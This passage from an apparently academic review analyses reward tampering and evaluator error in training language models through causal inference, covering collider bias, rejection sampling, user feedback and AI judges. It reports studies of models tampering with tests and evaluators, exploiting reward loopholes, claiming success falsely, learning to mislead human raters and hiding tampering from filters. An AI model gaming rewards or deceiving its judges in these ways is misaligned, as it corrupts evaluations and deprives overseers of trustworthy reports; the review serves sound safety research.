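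They then took the models that had not learned to tamper, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained tampering, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Tampering began near zero in all of them. In two, it peaked at 80–90% of attempts during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Others tampered less, and one model with 8 billion parameters hardly tampered at all. True performance stalled or fell as tampering spread.

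This resembles the worked example, in which the judge looks reliable before training and is almost useless afterwards. Reinforcement learning was not the only cause, since the same models had not tampered without the contaminated examples. Khalifa and colleagues also tested three smaller models, keeping the total at 2,000 examples and setting the tampered share at 5%, 10% or 20%. Higher shares led to earlier tampering, and epidemiologists treat this kind of dose-response pattern as evidence of causation.

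Two policies trained on the same task can corrupt different parts of the reward process. A model that had seen the contaminated examples almost always altered the test, while one trained through reinforcement learning alone altered the problem. By the definitions of Everitt and colleagues, altering the test is reward function tampering and altering the problem is probably input tampering, though this classification is an inference.

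Jose and Stastny provide the clearest control group. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The instructions included hints about the loopholes. In most runs, the model learned to exploit them, and the exploitation rate in those runs reached about 100% within 24 training steps. Other runs used the same model, training method and environment but closed the loopholes, so the comparison supports a causal role for the exploitable reward. The exploitation rate also counts programs hard-coded to fit the particular tests, so it does not measure tampering alone.

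The speed is less surprising given the experiment's design. Honest work received almost no reward, so exploiting a loophole had the largest possible advantage, and the hints meant the model didn't have to find the loophole itself. A model that had also trained on documents describing such exploits favourably learned them faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was exploiting the tests after 10 to 15 steps.

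*From Rebound to Remedy* shows that even the trend in tampering during training can mislead. When a model was given write access to its evaluator, its early attempts to tamper failed and it returned to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. Gupta and Joshi report that one model ended with a tampering rate of 99.9% and a true pass rate of 1.2%. Developers who checked while the model was returning to ordinary solutions would have seen tampering decline shortly before it became dominant.

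## When does selecting or filtering feedback create bias?

Developers rarely use all the feedback their agents generate. They may train only on the answers that scored best, or rely on ratings from the few users who give them. If both the agent's behaviour and the outcome affect which feedback remains, analysing only that feedback conditions on a collider and can create an association between them that was absent from the full data.

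### Patients who leave a trial

Hernán and Robins explain this with an invented trial of wasabi. An investigator randomly assigns 30 people to eat wasabi with their meals for a year and 30 to eat none. Wasabi has no effect, and 17 people die in each group, so the true risk ratio is 1. But the investigator loses contact with many participants and learns the outcomes of only 9 in the wasabi group and 22 in the other. Of the 9, 4 died, and of the 22, 11 died. The recorded risks are 44% and 50%, a ratio of 0.89, so wasabi appears to reduce the risk of death.

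Participants were more likely to drop out if they were eating wasabi, and also if they had heart disease at the start. The graph contains the path

wasabi → dropping out ← heart disease ← atherosclerosis → death.

Dropping out is a collider, and analysing only the people who stayed opens the path through it. Two thirds of each group started with heart disease. Among those who stayed, 4 out of 9 in the wasabi group and 12 out of 22 in the other group had started with it, so the remaining wasabi eaters were healthier at the start than the people they were compared with. Randomisation did not prevent this because the selection happened afterwards. If the volunteers had been unusually healthy when they joined, randomisation would have spread them evenly between the groups and the comparison would have been sound.

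Inverse probability weighting corrects the bias by weighting each person who stayed so that they also represent similar people who left. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their probability of staying, given their group and whether they had heart disease.

| Participants | Started | Stayed | Deaths among those who stayed | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
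| Wasabi, heart disease | 20 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Wasabi, no heart disease | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| No wasabi, heart disease | 20 | 12 | 9 | 5/3 | 20 | 15 |
| No wasabi, no heart disease | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

After weighting, each group again has 30 people and 17 deaths, and the ratio is 1.

Weighting works under three conditions. Exchangeability requires that, among people with the same treatment and the same recorded characteristics, those who stayed have the same average outcome as those who left. If the investigator had not recorded heart disease, the weights would have left the ratio at 0.89, and no test of the data can confirm that she recorded everything that matters. Positivity requires that every kind of participant has some chance of staying. If all 20 heart patients in the wasabi group had left, there would have been no similar participants to weight in their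 place. Consistency requires that the imagined study in which nobody leaves is well defined. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, for example, it is unclear what it would mean to eliminate every other cause of death. Hernán and Robins also assume that the outcome itself is measured correctly, the assumption most in doubt when the outcome is a reward.

### Success and tampering among rewarded episodes

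If both real success and tampering can earn a reward, the observed reward is a collider:

success → observed reward ← tampering.

Applying the trial's logic to this graph is an inference that we can check with arithmetic alone. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 episodes and tampers in 20, success and tampering are independent, and either one is enough to earn the reward.

| Episodes | All | Rewarded |
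|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without tampering | 40 | 40 |
| Succeeded and tampered | 10 | 10 |
| Failed and tampered | 10 | 10 |
| Failed without tampering | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

In the full data, the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it tampers. Among the rewarded episodes, every untampered one succeeded, because success is the only way to earn the reward without tampering, but only half of the tampered ones did. Tampered episodes also make up 33% of the rewarded episodes, compared with 20% of the full data.

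Filtering can create an association between tampering and success without changing the share of tampered episodes, and it can change that share without creating an association. If the developers randomly discard half of the tampered episodes from the rewarded set, tampering returns to its original 20%, but the untampered episodes still always succeed and the tampered ones still succeed half the time. A looser filter might instead keep 20% of the episodes with neither success nor tampering, 40% of those with exactly one of them and 80% of those with both. Tampering would again rise to 33%, but the success rate among the kept episodes would be 67% with or without tampering.

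People who study the rewarded episodes may wrongly conclude from the association that tampering halves the chance of success. The share of tampered episodes matters more for training, because an agent that learns to imitate the rewarded episodes will tamper in a third of its own. If its honest success rate stays at 50% and the developers repeat the procedure, tampering rises to 50% of episodes and then to 67%.

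Analyzing only the unrewarded episodes can be safer. Hernán and Robins describe a surgical operation and a gene variant that affect survival through separate mechanisms. The two are associated among people who died but independent among survivors. Likewise, suppose the judge misses 10% of successes and half of all tampering attempts fail, for unrelated reasons. The success rate among unrewarded episodes is about 9% with or without tampering, so selecting these episodes does not create an association between tampering and success.

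### Keeping only the highest-scoring answers

In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and developers train on the highest-scoring one. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) points out that training a model to imitate texts with high outcomes teaches it to write text that is correlated with high outcomes but may not cause them.

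The method is popular because it often works. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reviews evidence that discarding incorrect solutions can bring a model close to the results of full reinforcement learning, and that filtering can reduce reward hacking. But the effect depends on the type of misbehaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied rejection sampling to models with several types, using an independent reward model to choose the answers. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by 6.2 percentage points on average, which could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, fell in only 10% of runs, and the selection usually made it worse.

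Developers have an advantage over the wasabi investigator because they wrote the selection rule. If they decide whether to keep an episode based only on its recorded reward, then selection is independent of real success among episodes with the same recorded reward. Exchangeability therefore holds, but positivity fails because developers never keep low-scoring episodes. They can fix that by keeping a random tenth of those episodes and giving each a weight of 10. In the worked example, they would keep the 60 rewarded episodes and about 4 of the 40 unrewarded ones, and the tampering rate in the weighted data would again be 20%.

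The reward in those weighted data would still show 60 successes where there were 50. Weighting restores the episodes that the filter removed but does not correct their scores, so tampering breaks the assumption of accurate measurement. Restoring the original mix would also defeat the purpose of rejection sampling, which is to train on a better mix than the policy produces. To do that, developers need weights that remove the false successes, and they cannot get these weights from the recorded reward because it is the same for true and false successes.

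### Feedback that only some users give

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learned from "Love Reactions", which users of the Meta AI chatbot can give by pressing and holding on a response. Its training set contained a million examples, and the developers raised the share of positive ones to 10%. Epidemiologists do something similar in a case-control study, which recruits a larger share of sick people than of healthy ones. Developers can undo the oversampling with weights because they know how much they oversampled, but finding out why some users react and others do not is much harder.

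*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes biases in the ratings that users gave a production chatbot. Users often didn't give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead, so a model trained on their ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings by recognising the use instead of judging the answer. The developers did not train directly on these predicted ratings, but still used them to help rank answers for rejection sampling.

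Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying an answer. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act on it. A missing copy is therefore ambiguous, and more so in casual chat, where people rarely copy anything, than in factual questions. To test corrections, they took three datasets with known preferences and simulated which users would act. A model that treated every missing copy as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in true preferences. Standard inverse probability weighting gave little overall improvement, explaining 6%, 15% and 59%, which they attribute to its also treating missing copies as dislike. Their own method, which estimates how likely it is that each user who didn't copy the answer still liked it, explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

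They prove that this method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. Data on copying alone cannot establish that they are, because the copy rate is the share of users who liked the answer multiplied by the share of those who acted on it. A 20% copy rate could mean that 40% of users liked the answer and half of those copied it, or that 25% liked it and 80% of those copied it.

Wang and colleagues also assume that a copy always reflects a real preference, and mention accidental clicks as an exception. An agent that tricked users into clicking would violate this assumption more seriously. An agent could also bias optional feedback even if every rating were honest. Suppose half of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 10% of each half normally leave a rating, so 50 of the 100 ratings are positive. If the agent asks users who sound pleased to rate it, and 30% of satisfied users then do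 so, 150 of the 200 ratings are positive, and the approval rate rises from 50% to 75%.

Here tampering breaks exchangeability, because users who rate are happier than those who don't. Weighting could correct this only if the developers had recorded what made users more likely to respond, such as the agent's request and the signs of satisfaction that prompted it. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one, which leaves out most of the information needed to calculate the weights.

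Even if ratings are weighted perfectly for satisfaction, people who rate may want different things from people who don't. The *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* calls this generalisability bias and separates it from collider bias. It requires only that an effect differ between the people in the study and everyone else, so it can occur without a misleading path in the graph.

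### Data that passed a filter

In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the contaminated training examples had already passed a filter. The researchers followed common practice and kept only the solutions that passed the test, about 15,600 out of 16,000. Since they kept almost everything, the filter can barely have changed the share of tampered solutions, but it did change which failures remained. The stronger model that wrote the solutions sometimes cheated when it could not find a real solution, so tampering and failure were associated before any selection. The filter then removed the failures without tampering and kept those that passed the test because of tampering.

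When the researchers also removed the tampered solutions, the model that had been most susceptible hardly tampered in later reinforcement learning. Its true success rate settled at about 78%, the best result of any remedy they tried. Identifying the tampered solutions took a one-time check against the original problems. Weights based on the test result could not have replaced this check, because tampered and honest solutions had the same test result.

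Evaluations can select data in the same way. On a separate set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues report cheating as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise look perfectly honest. For one model, the rate rose from 4% to 41% during training. But conditioning on a pass also makes the rate depend on ability. Suppose two models each cheat successfully on 5 tasks out of 100, and one honestly solves 45 while the other solves 5. Their cheating rates among passing solutions are 10% and 50%.

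A filter may also miss the property that causes harm. Azarbal reports in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training on correctly labelled outcomes can still increase reward hacking when a model generates its answers under one prompt and then trains on them under another. The answers contained no hacks, but half of the accompanying reasoning traces mentioned the test cases and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The developers who trained on Love Reactions tried filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped only marginally.

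Weighting can undo an ordinary filter if the filter lets through a random sample of everything it would normally reject. But if the agent adapts to the filter, the consistency assumption behind weighting fails. Suppose developers discard every episode in which they detect tampering, and the agent learns to hide its tampering. The weighted data are supposed to show what would have happened without the filter, but the agent would then have had no reason to hide its tampering and would have behaved differently.

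### When the better answers carry a bias

Confounding, unlike selection bias, is present before anyone selects the data. Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example in which a dog checks a barometer before deciding whether to go out in a coat. The barometer predicts the weather because air pressure affects both (barometer ← pressure → weather). The dog can also press a button that sets the reading to high without changing the weather.

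One standard algorithm learned in all 10 runs to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat. Its average reward was 2.05, compared with 4.15 for an algorithm that learned only from its current policy and did not learn to do this. Ashton suggests, without testing the explanation, that the first algorithm went wrong because its stored experiences did not record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so it learned from a mix of genuine and faked readings. The reward in this example is correct, so pressing the button is not reward tampering, but if a feedback dataset similarly did not record tampering, it would be impossible to adjust for it.

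Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied confounding in the comparisons that people use to train language models. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave one of two kinds of answer with roughly equal probability. One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI". The other was poor and did not mention it. The kind of answer is a common cause of the keyword and the quality:

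keyword ← kind of answer → quality → preference.

GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers trained on the best and worst of each four. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword "AI" in 41.21% of these pairs, and only the rejected answer contained it in 0.12%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so the keyword itself was not the reason for its preference. In a survey of human raters, the preferred answer alone contained the keyword in 36.05% of pairs and the rejected answer alone in 1.31%.

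Under two standard training methods, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 0.194 to 1.00. When the researchers instead sampled 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the share rose from 0.20 to 0.60. Brand promotion, political propaganda and expressions of self-preservation also became more common under this kind of selection when the researchers tied them to quality in the same way.

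The control experiments support the causal graph. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share of keyword answers did not rise. The share still rose after the trigger words were removed, from 45.4% to 97.2% in a model that produced both kinds of answer for all prompts.

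Hahm and colleagues then replaced their reward model with four independent ones, which scored the answer with the keyword higher in only 13% to 30% of otherwise similar pairs. These models still gave higher scores to the fine-tuned model's answers with the keyword, because those answers were better, and selecting by these scores again increased the bias. The cause in this case was selection rather than measurement error. The scores were correctly higher for better answers, and selecting by them also raised the share of any other feature those answers tended to have.

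A biased dataset can also do harm on its own. The researchers used the comparisons to train reward models for two other language models, whose good answers did not tend to contain the keyword. After training, the keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Confounding can therefore enter through the reward model's training data or through the policy's answers, and correcting the training data does not remove the confounding that comes from the answers.

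### Attempts to separate quality from bias

Giving more weight to pairs in which the answer without the keyword won can, in principle, remove confounding from the comparisons. But only about 6 of the 5,120 pairs (0.12%) are of this kind, and each would have to count roughly 350 times to balance the others. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the general problem as limited latent positivity, meaning that some combinations of the underlying features are rare in the data or absent from it. In its experiments, standard reward models became much less accurate on examples that broke a correlation in their training data. According to the paper, unlimited data could solve this as long as every combination sometimes occurs, but a user's objective can affect both the prompts they write and how they judge the responses, which makes missing combinations more likely.

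Several methods try to build causal structure into the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation in two, trains one part to predict preferences, and removes information about preferences from the other. It tests the result on answer length and sycophancy. Researchers can only run such a test for unwanted features they know about, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that length and formatting are easier to detect than sycophancy. If a keyword and quality almost always occur together, the preference data provide little information about which part the keyword belongs in.

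*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using an instrumental variable, which affects people's preferences only by changing the quality of an answer. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, anything that made the model switch from poor answers to good ones would also have added the keyword, so it would not have been a valid instrument. The 2026 paper calls the influence of surface features confounding, but its graph has arrows from the response to those features and from those features to the estimated reward. This structure represents differential error, and the remedy is a better measure of quality.

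*RRM* (2024) adds artificial comparisons, some of which use good answers to other prompts as the rejected option, so that features unrelated to the prompt appear in both preferred and rejected answers. Hahm and colleagues found that this narrowed the imbalance without removing it. In the enlarged dataset, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 10.32% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4.11%. During training, the share of answers containing the keyword peaked at 0.67 with RRM and at 0.59 with InfoRM, a method that compresses the reward model's representation to discard irrelevant information. But the answers also improved less, winning only 70% and 64% of comparisons with the original model, respectively. With WARM, which averages several reward models, answers won more than 90% of comparisons, but the keyword appeared in every answer. When the researchers chose the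 best of several answers instead of training, none of the three methods prevented the keyword from becoming more common.

They also tried retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons from the latest policy. The bias still grew quickly in the first three rounds, but its growth had slowed substantially by the fifth. By then, both answers contained the keyword in 64.5% of pairs, up from 3.1% at the start, and in those pairs the keyword could not explain which answer won. This remedy also slowed the improvement in quality.

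Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between keyword and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They argue that a lasting solution must separate bias from quality in the model's own answers. If the model never writes a good answer without the keyword, even an accurate reward model cannot select one.

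## Do the errors of AI judges and human raters depend on the system they judge?

The errors of AI judges and human raters often depend on the system they judge, even when that system has no access to the judge. The best evidence is that AI judges of coding agents make different mistakes on different agents' work. Training may also make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one study, and a later critique found serious faults in how that study trained its models.

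### The same judges on 35 coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* examined 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems reported in open-source software. All 35 used the same simple program to run a language model as an agent, but with different models, settings or program versions. Three AI judges read each submission's patches (proposed code changes) for the same 250 problems and decided whether each patch solved its problem. The software's own tests served as the reference for success, and the judges didn't see the results. An outage stopped a fourth judge partway through, so the main analysis excludes it.

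To test for differential error, the study shuffled the agents' names among each problem's patches that failed the tests, and separately among those that passed. If a judge's errors depended only on the problem and the true result, the real data would show about as much variation between agents as the shuffled data. For every judge, the real variation was greater than in any of 9,999 shuffles, which is strong evidence against conditionally nondifferential error.

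The study also used 20 pairs of old and new versions, chosen before the verdicts were collected. The table shows how the judges' false-positive rates varied across the 35 agents, and how much their comparisons of the paired versions differed from the test results.

| Judge | Median FPR | Lowest and highest FPR | Pairs with detectable differential error | Average size of comparison error | The same after transported calibration |
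|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% | 12 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% | 9 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% | 11 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

Differential error was detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair. Simulated judges with conditionally nondifferential error produced such a detection in only about 1% of combinations. On average, differential error added 6.8 points to the new version's apparent gain and shrinkage subtracted 4.0, so the judges overstated the gain by 2.8 points. Because the two effects partly cancel, the total error can be smaller than the differential error.

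In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests could not confirm. For example, a change to the settings and software around Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate measured by the tests by 0.4 points, but two judges scored the change as a gain of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In 3 other comparisons, a judge missed an improvement that the tests detected. These 11 disagreements make up 18% of the comparisons, compared with about 33% for the simulated nondifferential judges. The rate is probably lower because an error in favour of new versions offsets some of the shrinkage that would otherwise hide real improvements.

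Transported calibration, which corrects the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one, raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points and did worse than no correction in 59 of the 60. With simulated nondifferential judges, whose error rates are the same for both versions, the same correction multiplied the error by only 1.7 on average, so noise in the estimated rates explains only part of the increase.

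### Stronger agents' failures are more convincing

The judges accepted failed patches more often when a more successful agent had written them. Depending on the judge, the false-positive rate on the same problems was 21 to 26 points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the other half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling a strong agent's successes from its failures.

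A follow-up found the same pattern in eight agents built on different software, OpenHands. The false-positive rate was 18 to 28 points higher for the four most successful agents than for the other four. The follow-up reused the same 250 problems, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

AgentRewardBench, which collects experts' verdicts on four agents' attempts at web tasks, provides some evidence that automatic evaluators' errors depend on the agent they judge. All 15 evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and the weakest agent's failures less often. But four agents are too few to establish a trend, and only 5 of the 14 evaluators based on language models showed detectable differential error.

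Imperfect tests could produce this pattern even with a perfect judge. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct patches, whichever agent wrote the patches. An agent with 90 correct patches out of 100 will have 19 recorded failures, 9 of which are correct. The judge will accept those 9, so it will appear to accept 47% of the agent's failures. An agent with 30 correct patches out of 100 will have 73 recorded failures, 3 of which are correct, and the judge will appear to accept 4%. Test errors that are nondifferential, meaning they occur at the same rate for every agent, can therefore make the judge's error rate appear to depend on the agent.

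To check for faulty tests, the study had another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 of the patches with access to the maintainers' fixes. These included 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 41 of these, about as often for strong agents as for weak ones. Adjusting for its verdicts lowered the judges' average false-positive rates by 2 to 4 points and barely changed their correlation with the agents' success. Faulty tests therefore seem to explain little of the pattern. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and the planned human review had not yet produced any labels.

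It is not clear why stronger agents' failures are more convincing. They might be near misses, which would look more like real solutions. If so, judges might also accept more failures on tasks that other agents can solve. They did on the web tasks but not on the coding problems, where the estimated false-positive rate was 38 to 48 points lower on problems that every other agent had solved than on problems that no other agent had.

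The judges in the main coding analysis saw only patches, so persuasive descriptions by strong agents cannot explain its results. A separate experiment, covering 21 agents and 100 problems, also showed judges the agent's closing message. Its placebo was a message by the same agent about another problem. Compared with no message, the real message changed the acceptance of failed patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges. The 95% intervals exclude average increases of more than about 3.5 points.

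*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that claims of success seem to matter more in customer-service conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges rated failed conversations 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent ended with a confident claim of success than when it admitted failure. These conversations may have differed in other ways, but a preliminary experiment also suggests that the claims influence judges. Replacing admissions of failure with confident claims changed about 20–25% of the verdicts. The coding experiment added a message to a patch instead of turning an admission of failure into a claim of success, so the two results do not contradict each other.

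Agents also differ in how often they falsely claim success. Advani found such claims in 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. We therefore expect a judge that treats a confident ending as evidence of success to have a higher false-positive rate for the Qwen model.

### A habit that reversed a comparison

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tau-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations and bases the reward on the final state of a database. Each agent attempted 155 tasks four times. On the retail tasks, Claude succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%. But the judge GPT-6 Sol scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The other three judges correctly scored Claude higher, but they overstated its nine-point lead as 11 to 21 points.

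One cause was a rule that agents should not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations. Breaking the rule does not affect the reward, but the judges were instructed to check whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 32% of those verdicts. The other 68% did not mention the rule and may have had other reasons. GPT-6 Sol never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations.

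Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on the definition of the true outcome. If success only requires leaving the database in the right state, GPT-6 Sol's error is differential. If success also requires following every rule, the reward mismeasures success, and GPT-6 Sol may be more accurate than it.

Requiring three of the four judges to accept a conversation reduced the error in the retail comparison to 0.5 points, because the judges' errors pointed in opposite directions. On the coding problems, a majority vote still left an average error of 4.3 points, because the judges tended to err in the same direction.

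Claude's habit creates the arrow A → U_Y, as tampering does. But the verdicts came long after the conversations and had no effect on Claude's reward, so misleading these judges could not have been an instrumental goal. The same is true of the coding agents, although training against similar judges might have shaped how some of them work. An agent's work can be hard to judge for many reasons, so differential error does not show that the agent has tampered.

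### Judges that share an agent's mistakes

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

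The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and we use it to mark two other models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the judge is also correct | 55 | 75 |
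| Correct, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong, with the same answer as the judge | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong, with a different answer from the judge | 31 | 7 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score given by the judge | 64 | 78 |

The judge gives credit whenever a model agrees with it, so the 30-point gap shrinks to 14. But its false-positive rate is higher for the stronger model (3 of 10 wrong answers, compared with 9 of 40 for the weaker one), because a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes are on questions the judge also gets wrong.

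Unlike this example, the coding study compared agents on the same problems, so a different mix of questions cannot explain its results. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them. A strong agent's wrong patch might therefore resemble what a strong judge would have written. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is right, choosing a judge from another company would only partly solve the problem.

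The evidence that judges favour agents from their own company is mixed. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had several judges score 25 configurations of customer-service agents on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. The two judges therefore treat Claude agents differently, but this comparison doesn't show which judge is biased. In the AgentRewardBench data, a Claude judge's rate of accepting failures as successes was 5.7 percentage points higher for Claude than for other agents on the same tasks, while a Llama judge's rate was 7.9 percentage points lower for Llama.

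Some apparent favouritism by AI judges comes from differences in the cases they judge. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges seemed to favour agents from their own model family, but the apparent preference disappeared after the analysis accounted for the type of fault.

Bodhwani and colleagues also found that a judge can be reliable for large differences and unreliable for small ones. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the 25 configurations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a reward based mainly on the final state of the database. But when two configurations' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge ranked the less successful one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with under 1% for wider gaps. Random error would also produce mistakes mostly in close pairs, so this result alone does not show differential error. Averaging four judges left the rate at 31%,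 because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Their errors may have been dependent, or the reward may have ranked some close pairs incorrectly by chance.

### The same models under different prompts

A scorer's errors can also depend on the prompt the model receives. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* asked six language models about 180 invented films, cities and scientists, using six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer checked whether each answer made an unsupported claim about the invented subject.

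In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time. But among answers in which the reference rater found no unsupported claim, the scorer wrongly flagged 7 of 21 for one kind of prompt and 1 of 38 for another. These counts are too small to rule out equal false-positive rates across the prompts (p = 0.11).

A larger sample, with 300 cases per prompt, contained the same models' answers to the same questions under different prompts. The scorer counted 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. The reference rater found a difference of only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8).

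A second rater also found a difference of 2.3 points, but the raters did not always agree so closely. When the prompt also insisted that the invented subject existed, the scorer reported an effect of 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 from the reference rater and 10.7 from the second. The scorer overstated this effect by 4.3 points if the reference rater was right, but by only 0.6 if the second was. Both raters were language models, so the study could not detect mistakes they shared.

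### Human raters and training on feedback

Human ratings can be unrelated to success even without training that makes answers more persuasive. Bodhwani and colleagues had a panel of three people rate 150 customer-service conversations without knowing their outcomes. The panel was satisfied with 17 of the 64 successful conversations and 23 of the 86 failed ones, about 27% of each, so its Youden's index as a judge of success was about 0. However, the panel was rating satisfaction, so this result is partly due to measuring the wrong quantity.

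In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes raters' errors. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. The training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human approval. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

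For the reading task, 35 raters had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. The reference labels came from readers without a time limit and from a full set of program tests.

| Task and source of the training reward | Raters' FPR before training | Raters' FPR after training |
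|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. The raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The raters probably didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, raters mistook wrong answers for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards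 caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

A critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training setup on the reading task made correct answers very hard to learn. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the text.

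Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their reproduction of the original setup.

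The study did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain the programming model or test the other reward model for the reading task. The programming setup also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

The raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models even though they had the full passages, and the critique does not explain this difference. The study is still evidence that human error can differ between two policies, and that training on a flawed reward can cause the difference. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF causes such a difference, since a competent developer would try to give the reward model enough information to recognise a correct answer.

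Persuasive arguments increased the model's reward in this experiment, whereas Claude's habit in tau-bench brought it no reward from the judges it misled. This creates a directed path from the model's answer, through how convincing it seemed, to its reward. Whether following this path counts as tampering depends on the answer. Inventing a quotation from the passage distorts the information a rater receives, so it is close to input tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model's incorrect programs had more complicated structures and fewer reusable parts. This made their mistakes harder to find, but complicated code alone is not tampering.

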